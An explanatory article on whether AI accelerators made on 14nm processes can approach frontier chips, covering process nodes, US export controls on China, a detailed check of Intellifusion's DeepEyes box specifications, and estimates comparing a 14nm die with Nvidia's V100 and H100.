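# AI chips made on older process nodes: how close a 14nm design can come to the frontier, and what that means for hardware restrictions

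## What process nodes are and how hardware restrictions use them

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the best of them with its newest technology. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced accelerators, and the machines that make them, to China. Some Chinese companies have responded by designing accelerators for "14nm" manufacturing technology, which is more than ten years old. They say these chips can rival Nvidia products made with "4nm" technology, and some observers conclude that hardware restrictions no longer work.

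Judging that conclusion requires knowing what a newer generation of chipmaking adds to an AI chip and what the rules restrict.

### Transistors and process nodes

A chip computes with transistors, microscopic electrical switches on a piece of silicon. A few of them form a logic gate, a few thousand form a circuit that multiplies two numbers, and a large AI accelerator has tens of billions. The more of these multiplier circuits a designer fits on the silicon, the more arithmetic the chip does in each clock cycle.

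A process node is a named generation of chipmaking technology, such as 14nm or 4nm. Smaller numbers still mark more advanced technology, but the number no longer matches the size of any real feature (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). On a typical 5nm process, for example, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 50nm apart. Manufacturers also use the names inconsistently. TSMC's and Samsung's 10nm processes are between Intel's 14nm and 10nm processes in density.

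Transistors per square millimetre are a better guide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin generation. SMIC is China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Epoch AI's figure for SMIC's best process in mass production is 113 million.

Newer nodes also save energy. Each time a transistor switches on and off, it charges and discharges a small capacitance $C$ at a voltage $V$, which takes roughly $CV^2$ of energy. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, and some new nodes run at a slightly lower voltage, so the same multiplication takes less energy. But voltage has fallen only a little since the mid-2000s, so energy per operation has improved more slowly than density.

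A designer using an older node can partly make up for its lower density by using more silicon. A single logic die (one piece of silicon with computing circuits) is limited to about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, but one package can hold several dies. The older node's higher energy use is harder to offset, because every added die draws power and gives off heat.

### Lithography

Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The chipmaker then etches the pattern into the material below and repeats the process for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use 193nm light, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm light. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and only the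 Dutch company ASML sells the machines.

A chipmaker without EUV can make somewhat finer patterns than one DUV exposure allows by splitting a dense pattern into several simpler exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it to overlaying several coarse stencils to make one detailed image. SMIC used multi-patterning to reach 7nm in 2022, which many experts had thought impossible. But every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one. Epoch AI expects these difficulties, together with export controls on lithography machines, to keep SMIC from going beyond a 5nm-class process before the end of the decade.

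14nm is much less demanding. Manufacturers brought it into volume production around 2014 with DUV machines, about five years before EUV was ready for factory use. A company that designs for 14nm gives up density and energy efficiency, but it doesn't need EUV machines, which China cannot buy.

### The four quantities that matter in an AI chip

An accelerator's two main parts are the logic die and the memory. The leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. These stacks sit beside the logic die in the same package. The logic die and memory are mounted on an interposer, a slice of silicon whose thousands of very fine wires carry far more data than a circuit board's wiring could.

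Four quantities decide how useful the whole assembly is for AI:

- Arithmetic rate, in trillions of operations a second. The unit is TFLOPS for floating-point numbers and TOPS for integers; a thousand TFLOPS make one PFLOPS.
- Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a second that the chip can read from or write to its memory.
- Memory capacity, in gigabytes. If a model does not fit, its operator has to spread it over several chips.
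- Links to other chips, again in bytes a second. Large models run on many chips at once, and slow links leave the processors waiting.

Only the arithmetic rate depends heavily on the logic die's process node. Bandwidth and capacity depend mostly on the memory and how the manufacturer connects it, and the links depend on input and output circuits and the network. A well-designed 14nm chip can in principle match a newer one on bandwidth, capacity and links, so the claims are worth testing properly.

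A chip's arithmetic rate depends on the number format it uses. Neural networks can work with numbers of 16 bits (FP16 and BF16), 8 bits (FP8, or INT8 for integers) or 4 bits (FP4). Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller multipliers and less data traffic, so the same silicon can process more of them per second. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, an accelerator due in late 2026, reaches 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. If the rate doubles each time the number length halves, comparing one chip's FP4 rate with another's BF16 rate overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of four.

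### Training, inference and the two stages of inference

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over large amounts of data. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it depends on the connections between chips as well as on their arithmetic speed. Inference means using the finished model. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload.

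Language model inference has two stages that use the hardware very differently. In prefill, the chip reads the user's prompt, and in decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

A model with 70 billion parameters in an 8-bit format fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, a chip reads all 70 gigabytes and performs about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The Ascend 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, which is enough to produce at most 57 tokens a second. Its arithmetic rate could support about 7,000, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

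Operators narrow this gap by answering many users at once, so that the chip uses each reading of the parameters for all of them. They cannot always close it, because each conversation also needs its own working memory. The problem mostly disappears in prefill, where the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together. It can then use one reading for thousands of tokens, and the arithmetic rate becomes the limit.

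Huawei sells the same logic die in two versions for this reason. The 950PR, for prefill, has only 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and the 950DT has two and a half times as much. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has too little HBM for all its chips, so it saves HBM for the work that needs it. A chip can therefore be as good as an Nvidia chip at one stage but not the other.

### Why governments restrict hardware

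Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring computing hardware. Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for it, which rests on two premises. The first is that computing power matters. The amount used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and the added computation had reliably produced better models. The second is that governments can control hardware more easily than the other ingredients of AI, for which they give four reasons.

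Large collections of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's flagship accelerator of 2022, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds them can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Their supply chain is concentrated, with TSMC making most advanced chips and ASML making all EUV machines.

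The argument about older nodes depends on the last of these properties, concentrated supply. Sastry and colleagues describe that concentration for chips at 7nm and below, but a 14nm chip needs neither EUV nor TSMC's most advanced factories. Excludability is also weaker, at least for the United States, which cannot withhold a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and uses at home. The other two properties are less affected. 14nm accelerators are as easy to count as any others, and they should draw more power for the same amount of computation.

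Sastry and colleagues also report the worry that restrictions speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain, and the reply that China had pursued that goal long before 2022. The CSIS essay argues that the controls are about advanced AI and only incidentally about semiconductors, and that they are meant to raise the cost of competing at the frontier, not to achieve a perfect embargo. On that view, how much computing power China can gather in one place matters far more than whether a Chinese accelerator exists.

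### Where the restrictions act, and how they developed

US restrictions mainly cover sales of finished chips, memory (above all HBM) and chipmaking equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, US licence requirements can also apply to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which includes much of what Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers produce. The US government also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need licences for goods that others may buy freely.

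The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the rules up to September 2025. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, began requiring licences for certain advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with versions for China that fell just below the limits. One of these, the A800, exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the original. A year later BIS widened its criteria to cover these versions, and Nvidia brought out the H20, which had less computing power but fast memory. In December 2024 BIS added China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on equipment for advanced packaging, the step that joins several dies in one package.

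The US then both tightened and loosened its controls during 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. BIS began requiring licences for the H20 that spring, but in August it approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. In September it ended a standing authorisation for US exports to Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.

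Two steps in 2026 concern who ends up using the chips. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are located, though officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). The second step dealt with Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

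Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies with a Chinese parent. (Because of an executive order, its text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".) The rule also extends licensing to five more countries, narrows the ways foundries can clear chips for certain foreign designers, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

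### What an older node would change

Most of these steps concern access to foreign chips. A Chinese company that designs its own accelerator and has it made in China does not need to import one. If the design also avoids HBM, the controls on that memory don't affect it either. That leaves the controls on equipment, where 14nm is close to the threshold. The Congressional Research Service describes licensing guidance for SMIC that restricts technology below 10nm but not at 14nm, while later US rules count 16nm and 14nm logic as "advanced-node". The open question is which of these three restrictions would still have an effect if an older node is good enough.

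Whether an older-node chip is good enough depends on what it is used for, and the two best-known Chinese examples differ greatly. DeepEyes, presented by Shenzhen's Intellifusion in 2024, is a cheap box for running AI models and is far below the frontier. The DF1000, from the Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin, is a data-centre accelerator with memory stacked close to the processor in place of HBM, and its claimed figures come much closer to Nvidia's. Li (2026) reported its July launch in *China's Orient Computing unveils 14nm AI chip designed to bypass HBM constraints*, which uses another English name for the company. Evidence that DeepEyes is cheap and easy to make has no bearing on whether China can train frontier models, and the DF1000's specifications, even if accurate, don't show how many of the chips anyone can produce.

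## Reading a specification sheet: the DeepEyes box

DeepEyes is a small computer for companies that want to run AI models on their own premises. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker launches 14nm AI processor that's 90% cheaper than GPUs* gives two main figures for it, 48 TOPS and a price of 1,000 yuan (about $140). GPUs are the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. A reader can check such figures using only multiplication and division, but has to know which numbers belong together and which are missing from the sheet.

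### The device and its maker

The box contains a DeepEdge10Max, a chip that combines ordinary processor cores with an AI accelerator. The cores use RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without paying for a licence. According to Intellifusion, Chinese factories make the chip with 14nm technology. The company assembles it from chiplets, small dies that sit in one package and exchange data directly, so it can design one die and sell chips of several sizes. Its chips also include licensed processor and interface designs, according to the risk factors in its draft listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filing site.

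Intellifusion also announced a lighter box with a 24 TOPS DeepEdge10Pro for late 2024, and a 96 TOPS DeepEdge10Ultra for the first half of 2025. Neither name appears in its later product lists. A company disclosure in GMT8 Press' *YunTian Inspires Innovation* (2025) lists four finished chips: the DeepEdge10C, the standard DeepEdge10, the 10Max and the 200. The HKEXnews filing lists the same four in 2026, rated at 8, 16, 64 and 128 "T". In July 2025, Li's *Intellifusion's stealth mission* reported the launch of the DeepEdge200, which may have taken the Ultra's place. Neither list has a chip that corresponds to the Pro.

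Intellifusion's background is in video surveillance. It put its 2018 chip into smart cameras and police terminals, according to *云天励飞董事长陈宁：聚焦AI芯片战略* (齐, 2025), an interview with its chairman, Chen Ning. Its software can search camera images for a particular person or vehicle, and its urban-management system spots unlicensed street vendors and badly parked e-bikes. The US government put the company on the Entity List in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

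In the HKEXnews filing, Intellifusion reports that AI chips and related products brought in 23.8 million yuan in 2025, less than 2% of its revenue. Most of the total came from consumer gadgets and renting out computing power. The company describes itself as one of China's top three providers of products and services related to AI inference chips, and reports a market share below 1% in a footnote.

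### From 48 TOPS to H100-equivalents

Comparing DeepEyes with an H100 requires a common unit. US export rules supply one, total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations a second} \times \text{bit length of the number format}$$

If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The rate has to be the dense one, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication, including those by zero.

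Multiplying by the bit length puts different formats on roughly the same scale. Nvidia lists the H100 at 989 TFLOPS in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8, both dense. The products $989 \times 16$ and $1{,}979 \times 8$ are each about 15,800. For DeepEyes, taking the 48 TOPS as dense INT8 operations:

$$48 \times 8 = 384 \qquad\qquad \frac{15{,}800}{384} \approx 41$$

One box is therefore about 2.4% of an H100-equivalent, and 41 boxes match one H100 on paper. They would have cost a little under $5,800, while an H100 sold for $25,000 or more.

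The box's performance and price are both less certain than they look. The 2026 filing lists the DeepEdge10Max at 64 "T", a third more than at the launch, in a chart that gives no number format. Perhaps the box runs the chip at reduced speed or with part of it switched off. If 64 TOPS at INT8 is right, 31 boxes would be enough instead of 41. The price is even less certain, because unwire.hk (2024) reported it as 千元級, "in the thousand-yuan class", which in Chinese can mean several thousand. At 3,000 yuan each, 41 boxes would cost about $17,000, which would eliminate most of the saving.

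Intellifusion's chip revenue in 2025 was 23.8 million yuan. If all of it had come from DeepEyes boxes at 1,000 yuan each, the company would have sold about 24,000 boxes. Together they would amount to about 580 H100-equivalents, a small fraction of one frontier training cluster.

### Which language models the box can run

In decode, memory bandwidth sets the upper limit on speed for a single user:

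$$\text{tokens a second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of parameters read per token}}$$

The launch reports give neither the size nor the bandwidth of DeepEyes' memory. That is a serious gap for a product meant to run large models, and any estimate has to be based on a similar device. Banana Pi's *BananaPi BPI-SM10* is a suitable one, a small RISC-V board with 60 TOPS and published memory figures. It uses LPDDR5, the type of memory found in phones and laptops, on a 64-bit connection that makes 6.4 billion transfers a second. Each transfer carries eight bytes, so the bandwidth is 51.2 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 gigabytes a second for an H100.

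If DeepEyes has the same bandwidth as the Banana Pi board, these are the upper limits for one user, with every parameter in an 8-bit format:

| Parameters | Size of model | DeepEyes, tokens a second | H100, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 GB | 51 | 3,350 |
| 7 billion | 7 GB | 7 | 480 |
| 13 billion | 13 GB | 4 | 260 |
| 70 billion | 70 GB | 0.7, if it fitted | 48 |

Storing the parameters in 4 bits would halve the sizes and double the speeds, but reduce quality somewhat. Real devices stay below these limits. The figures in the middle column are proportional to the width of the memory connection.

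At seven tokens a second, the box could run a 7-billion-parameter model as a tolerable chatbot for one person, since people read at roughly five tokens a second. It is much less suitable for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. At that speed, 3,000 tokens of working take about seven minutes.

unwire.hk also reported that DeepEyes can run Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at a size of around ten billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version is the closest match. It would need 13 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits, or half that at 4 bits, so the claim is plausible if four tokens a second counts as running. In Gelonghui's *Yun Tian Li Fei (688343.SH) has built a "Deep Eye" AI module*, however, Intellifusion connects Llama 2 with its X5000, an accelerator card built on the same chip design, and presents the box separately as a product for small and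 medium-sized firms. A result on the card doesn't have to carry over to the box.

The bandwidth limit can also be used to check other makers' claims. Banana Pi advertises more than 10 tokens a second on a model with 30 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, such a model fills 15 gigabytes, so a bandwidth of 51.2 gigabytes a second allows only 3.4 tokens a second if every parameter is read for each token. The model is probably a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If 3 billion are active, the limit rises to 34 tokens a second and the advertised speed is believable. DeepEyes could benefit in the same way if its memory can hold the whole model.

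### Why 41 boxes do not add up to an H100

Even on memory, 41 boxes have respectable combined figures, but the memory is split into 41 separate pieces and each box needs its own copy of the model. With the bandwidth assumed above, the boxes would have a total of 2,100 gigabytes a second, nearly two thirds of the H100's figure. If each has 8 gigabytes of memory, they hold 328 gigabytes in total, against the H100's 80.

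The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 takes up 7 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and a 2,000-token conversation needs about 1 gigabyte more of working memory. A box with 8 gigabytes can therefore hold only one conversation. It reads all 8 gigabytes for each token and produces about 6 tokens a second, so all 41 boxes together produce about 260. An H100 can hold about 70 such conversations alongside one copy of the parameters. It reads its full 80 gigabytes about 42 times a second, and each reading produces one token for each of the 70 users. That comes to about 2,900 tokens a second, eleven times the boxes' total. With 16 gigabytes each, the boxes would reach a bit over a third of the H100's total, but each user would get only about three tokens a second.

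With larger models, the links between boxes matter too. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits fits on one H100 but would have to be divided among at least nine boxes with 8 gigabytes each. If each box holds a few of the model's layers and passes its result to the next, only one box at a time works on a given user's token, so the speed stays at 0.7 tokens a second. For all the boxes to work on the same token at once, they would have to exchange partial results more than a hundred times per token. H100s in a server do this over links that carry 900 gigabytes a second. Intellifusion's launch figures don't cover networking, but a cheap box probably has gigabit Ethernet, which carries 0.125 gigabytes a second.

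Such a connection is far too slow for training. In the simplest arrangement, each machine computes corrections to the parameters, and the machines average them before the next step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the corrections take up 14 gigabytes in BF16. Sending them once over gigabit Ethernet takes nearly two minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

These weaknesses come from cheap memory and networking, not from the 14nm process, and a designer can replace both at extra cost. Dongfang Suanxin claims its 14nm chip has more memory bandwidth than the H100, according to TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip, Claims Higher Memory Bandwidth* (2026). Intellifusion is moving in the same direction. In the HKEXnews filing, it plans a cloud inference series, DeepVerse, with its first chip due in 2027 and memory stacked in three dimensions. The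 company describes joining the memory and processor wafers face to face through direct copper contacts, a method called hybrid bonding. A series for robots, DeepXBot, should follow within three years.

### Where comparisons go wrong

Mixing number formats is probably the easiest mistake to make. Comparing DeepEyes' 48 TOPS in INT8 with the H100's 989 TFLOPS in BF16 suggests that 21 boxes equal one H100, which is half the correct number. Headline figures for small devices often use the shortest format available. CNX Software's *Sipeed MaixBox M4N AI Box with 43.2 TOPS AXera AX650N SoC* gives the chip's speed as 43.2 TOPS in INT4 but only 10.8 in INT8. The M4N therefore looks almost as fast as DeepEyes but has less than a quarter of its speed in the same format. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the format beside each number and treating a figure without one as unknown.

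Manufacturers double many advertised figures by assuming sparsity. Some accelerators can skip half the multiplications if the developer has first set half of the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, but most models don't have that pattern. With sparsity, Nvidia's FP8 figure for the H100 is about 3,960 TFLOPS, which would make it equal to 82 DeepEyes boxes. The sparsity label is easily lost. Radxa's *Fogwise AIRbox Q900 Features* lists "200 TOPS@INT8(Sparse)" in one place and "200 TOPS" in another. The DeepEyes reports don't specify whether the box's 48 TOPS is a dense or sparse figure. If it is sparse, the box's TPP would fall to 192.

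Some makers also invent units. DEEPX (2025) lists a plug-in module at "25 TOPS (=200 eTOPS / INT8)". The 200 makes the module look four times as fast as DeepEyes, which is rated at 48 TOPS, but the module's INT8 rate is about half that of DeepEyes.

A more serious error in the DeepEyes coverage is the claim that the 48 TOPS figure measures training performance. Tom's Hardware and Zuhair, in *Chinese AI Firm Unveils “DeepEye” AI Box, Featuring Up To 48 TOPS*, both described it as "int8 training performance". ITC.ua left out the number format and wrote "48 TOPS of training performance". INT8 is a format for inference. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, too few to record most of the tiny adjustments made in training. Developers usually train in BF16, or in FP8 with the parameters stored more precisely. Training also needs far more memory than inference. The common method takes about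 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The mistake may have started in translation. Tom's Hardware quotes Chen on the price of "all-in-one training and pushing machines". "Pushing" is apparently a literal translation of 推, the first character of the Chinese word for inference. Intellifusion did claim, according to unwire.hk, that the box supports both training and inference, and it may allow some adjustment of small models. But in the filing, the company says it plans to keep focusing "exclusively on AI inference".

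Price per TOPS is a poor guide to the price of useful output. The boxes cost less than a quarter as much per TOPS as a $25,000 H100. But in the Llama 2 example with 8 gigabytes a box, they cost about $22 per token per second, compared with about $9 for the H100, excluding servers and electricity. With 16 gigabytes a box at the same price, they would cost about $5, less than the H100, but would be very slow for each user. Which is cheaper therefore depends on the memory size, which the launch reports don't give.

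The claim that DeepEyes is "90% cheaper than GPUs" depends on which GPU is meant. In the fullest version, from unwire.hk, Intellifusion priced the box at 10% of "similar GPU products" and promised that it would cover more than 90% of uses with more than 90% of the accuracy. The company named no product and, in that report, no test. If 1,000 yuan is a tenth of the GPU's price, the GPU costs about $1,400. Even the top of the thousand-yuan class implies a GPU under $14,000, which rules out an H100. The comparison fits something like Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a US list price of $1,599 and about 660 dense INT8 TOPS. That card costs about $2.40 per TOPS, and DeepEyes costs about $2.90 at its lowest price. The box is cheaper overall because it has less computing power, although it is a complete computer and the card is not.

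### What the box is good for

DeepEyes suits jobs where a small model runs constantly near the source of its data. If an object-recognition network needs 30 billion operations per video frame, the box could process about 530 frames a second at a third of its peak rate, enough for some 20 cameras. Such networks are small and do a lot of arithmetic for each parameter they read, so slow memory limits them much less than it limits a language model. A local box also avoids the cost of sending all that video to a data centre.

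The chip family's known uses are consistent with this. Gelonghui mentions smart transport and cleaning robots. In the HKEXnews filing, Intellifusion describes DeepEdge10 chips that recognise cars parked at the roadside, and a customer's home hub, due in 2026, that uses the same DeepEdge10Max as DeepEyes. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Microsoft required 40 TOPS for an "AI PC" in 2024, so the nearest Western equivalent to DeepEyes is a good laptop of its year, which offers about as much AI arithmetic.

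A 14nm chip is good enough for this kind of work, and a Chinese company can sell one made on a domestic process at a low price. But a buyer with 20 cameras or a cleaning robot would never have considered an H100. DeepEyes competes with other small inference chips, and its performance is far below the level at which US rules begin to restrict accelerators.

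## Estimating what a 14nm processor can compute

DeepEyes is slow partly because its processor is small. A 14nm die can be as large as an H100's, and its designer can fill it with whatever circuits suit AI best, so a cheap box like DeepEyes doesn't show how much a 14nm processor can compute.

The peak arithmetic rate of an accelerator follows from two numbers:

$$\text{operations a second} = 2 \times \text{multiply-add circuits} \times \text{clock frequency}$$

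The factor of two comes from manufacturers counting the multiplication and the addition separately. A newer node fits more arithmetic circuits on a die and usually lets them run faster. The designer also affects the result by choosing the number format and how much of the die to use for arithmetic. Judging a 14nm chip therefore requires separating the effects of the node from those of the design.

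### The same area of silicon, five years apart

Nvidia's V100 (2017) and H100 (2022) have dies of almost exactly the same size, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. TSMC made the V100 with a 12nm process, which refined its 16nm technology and belongs to roughly the same generation as other companies' 14nm processes.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12nm | 7nm | 4nm-class |
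| Die area, mm² | 815 | 826 | 814 |
| Transistors, billions | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 |
| Dense FP16 rate, TFLOPS | 125 | 312 | 989 |
| Maximum power, watts | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| TFLOPS per watt | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Processor blocks in use | 80 | 108 | 132 |
| Multiply-adds per block and clock cycle | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Clock, GHz | 1.53 | 1.41 | about 1.83 |

The V100's figures come from a white paper by NVIDIA (2017), and the A100's come from NVIDIA's later white paper on the H100, which gives a preliminary figure of 1,000 TFLOPS for the H100. NVIDIA's product page now lists 1,979 TFLOPS, but that figure assumes sparsity, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet. The H100's clock speed can be calculated from its other figures.

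From the V100 to the H100, throughput rose 7.9-fold, while the number of transistors rose only 3.8-fold. The factors in the last rows of the table multiply to give the whole gain. The H100 has 1.65 times as many processor blocks, each block does four times as much matrix arithmetic per clock cycle, and the clock is 1.2 times as fast.

Another way to divide the gain comes closer to separating node from design. If each transistor had kept doing the same amount of arithmetic per cycle, the denser process would have given a factor of 3.8, and the faster clock would have brought that to about 4.5. The remaining factor of 1.7, which brings the total to 7.9, comes from design, because Nvidia got more matrix arithmetic out of each transistor. The faster clock is due partly to the newer process, which allows a higher frequency, and partly to Nvidia letting the H100 draw 2.3 times as much power.

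Between the V100 and the A100, throughput rose 2.5-fold, about as much as the transistor count, which rose 2.6-fold. Between the A100 and the H100, throughput more than tripled, while the transistor count rose by only half and power by three quarters. According to NVIDIA's H100 white paper, each processor block became twice as fast at the same clock.

A designer has this much freedom because the arithmetic circuits are small. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, lists the areas of basic circuits on a 45nm process. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes 1,640 square micrometres, and a 32-bit adder to collect the results takes 4,184. The V100 has 40,960 of these multiply-add circuits. Even at 45nm they would cover only about 240 of the chip's 815 square millimetres, and at the V100's actual 12nm they cover far less. Most of the die stores data, moves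 it and controls the work.

The comparison also gives a first estimate for an older node. Suppose a company copied the H100's design, with the same share of transistors for each purpose, onto a V100-sized die at 12nm and ran it at the V100's clock:

$$\frac{989}{3.8 \times 1.2} \approx 218 \text{ TFLOPS in FP16}$$

In 8-bit formats the rate would be about 436 trillion operations per second, since halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, as it does on the H100. That is 22% of an H100-equivalent, so matching one H100 would take about four and a half such dies. This estimate comes from scaling alone. A real chip would have to allocate its smaller number of transistors differently, but it would not require new manufacturing technology.

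Power is a harder constraint. At the V100's efficiency, 989 TFLOPS would take about 2,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Some of the efficiency improvement between the V100 and the H100 came from design, so a good 12nm chip should need less. Using more dies and running each at lower power would save more electricity, up to a point. Nvidia's 2017 white paper gives the example of running the V100 at 50–60% of its maximum power while keeping 75–85% of its performance. At the middle of both ranges, a designer could reach the H100's rate with 5.7 dies and about 1,600 watts.

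### How much of Nvidia's progress came from the process

People who think older nodes can compete often cite a slide from Dally's talk. It shows Nvidia's best rate for inference on a single chip rising from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 with the H100. Dally divided this thousandfold gain into four factors:

- Number formats, from 32-bit floating point down to 8 bits: about 16-fold.
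- Complex instructions, which do more arithmetic at a time: about 12.5-fold.
- The manufacturing process, from 28nm to 5nm: about 2.5-fold.
- Sparsity: about 2-fold.

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the talk, contrasts this with the previous generation of engineers, who could rely mostly on the physics of smaller, faster chips. If the process contributed only 2.5 out of 1,000, a company stuck at 14nm would seem to be missing very little.

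However, the figure of 2.5 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's specifications. The K40, which is closely related to the chip Dally starts from, is a 28nm chip with 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors on a die 1.5 times as large, so it fits 7.6 times as many into each square millimetre.

Ordinary 32-bit calculations offer a test of the process's share, because both chips can do them without matrix instructions or sparsity and the other three factors hardly affect them. The K40 reaches 5 TFLOPS on these calculations and the H100 reaches 67, 13 times as much. The gain is about 9-fold per square millimetre and, because the H100 draws three times the power, about 4.5-fold per watt. These figures are upper limits on the process's contribution, since they also include ordinary improvements in circuit design. Dally's slide doesn't explain how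 he arrived at 2.5, which may describe energy per operation under narrower assumptions. His four factors already multiply to 1,000, which leaves no separate factor for the larger die or the tripled power.

Even on the least favourable reading, design contributed much of the gain from the K40 to the H100. The H100's 4,000 TOPS are 800 times the K40's rate. If the process, the larger die and the extra power account for a 13-fold gain, then number formats, instructions and sparsity account for about 60-fold. Most real models don't get the twofold gain from sparsity, so for them design contributes about 30-fold.

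A more basic problem with using the slide to argue for older nodes is that it compares Nvidia's chips with earlier Nvidia chips. A 14nm chip that uses 8-bit numbers and matrix instructions will easily beat a 28nm chip from 2012. But the H100 uses them too, so the difference between it and the 14nm chip is largely the process, which is what the estimate of four and a half dies measures. According to a summary of a lecture by Dally, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's gain had reached 5,000-fold over 12 years, with 4-bit formats and several dies per package among the main causes.

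An older-node chip can exceed the estimate only if its designer does something that Nvidia has chosen not to do, or has done less thoroughly. Usually that means giving up some of a GPU's versatility.

### Shorter numbers and bigger instructions

Halving the length of the numbers being multiplied cuts a multiplier's area and energy use by more than half. Multiplying two numbers by hand means multiplying every digit of the first by every digit of the second, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. In Dally's 45nm figures, a 16-bit floating-point multiplication uses 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2. The multiplier's area falls from 1,640 to 282 square micrometres, nearly sixfold.

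Nvidia's chips gain only a factor of two from moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, because they have to support many formats and because the same wires can carry only twice as many 8-bit numbers. A chip designed mainly for 8-bit integers can gain more, but it is poorly suited to training.

Going to 4 bits is harder because there are only 16 possible values. Dally described a method, VS-Quant, that gives every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. A group of small numbers then uses all 16 values for its narrow range, and an unusually large number elsewhere in the model doesn't reduce its precision. Nvidia's researchers built a test chip that uses this method. It did twice as many 4-bit as 8-bit multiplications per cycle and lost almost no accuracy on BERT, an older language model. The scale factors added 0.8% to the chip's energy use. The researchers made the chip at 5nm, but the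 method doesn't depend on the process node.

Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimated that this takes 30 picojoules on the 45nm process. A simple 16-bit multiply-add instruction uses only 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic, so 95% of its energy is overhead. One of Nvidia's 8-bit matrix instructions uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic, which reduces the overhead to 16% of the total. Most of the advantage that AI accelerators have over ordinary processors comes from this reduction. Little remains to be gained, because removing the last 16% would make a chip only about 1.2 times as efficient.

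### Keeping the model on the chip

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. In Dally's figures, reading 32 bits from off-chip DRAM takes 640 picojoules. Reading them from SRAM, the fast memory on the same die as the logic, takes 50 picojoules if the memory is elsewhere on the chip and 5 if it is right beside the multiplier. Four 8-bit numbers fit in 32 bits, so fetching one of them from DRAM takes as much energy as 800 multiplications. The figures are for old technology and LPDDR, and HBM is more efficient, but the order is the same. A chip that kept all its data on the die could save a lot of energy and avoid waiting for DRAM.

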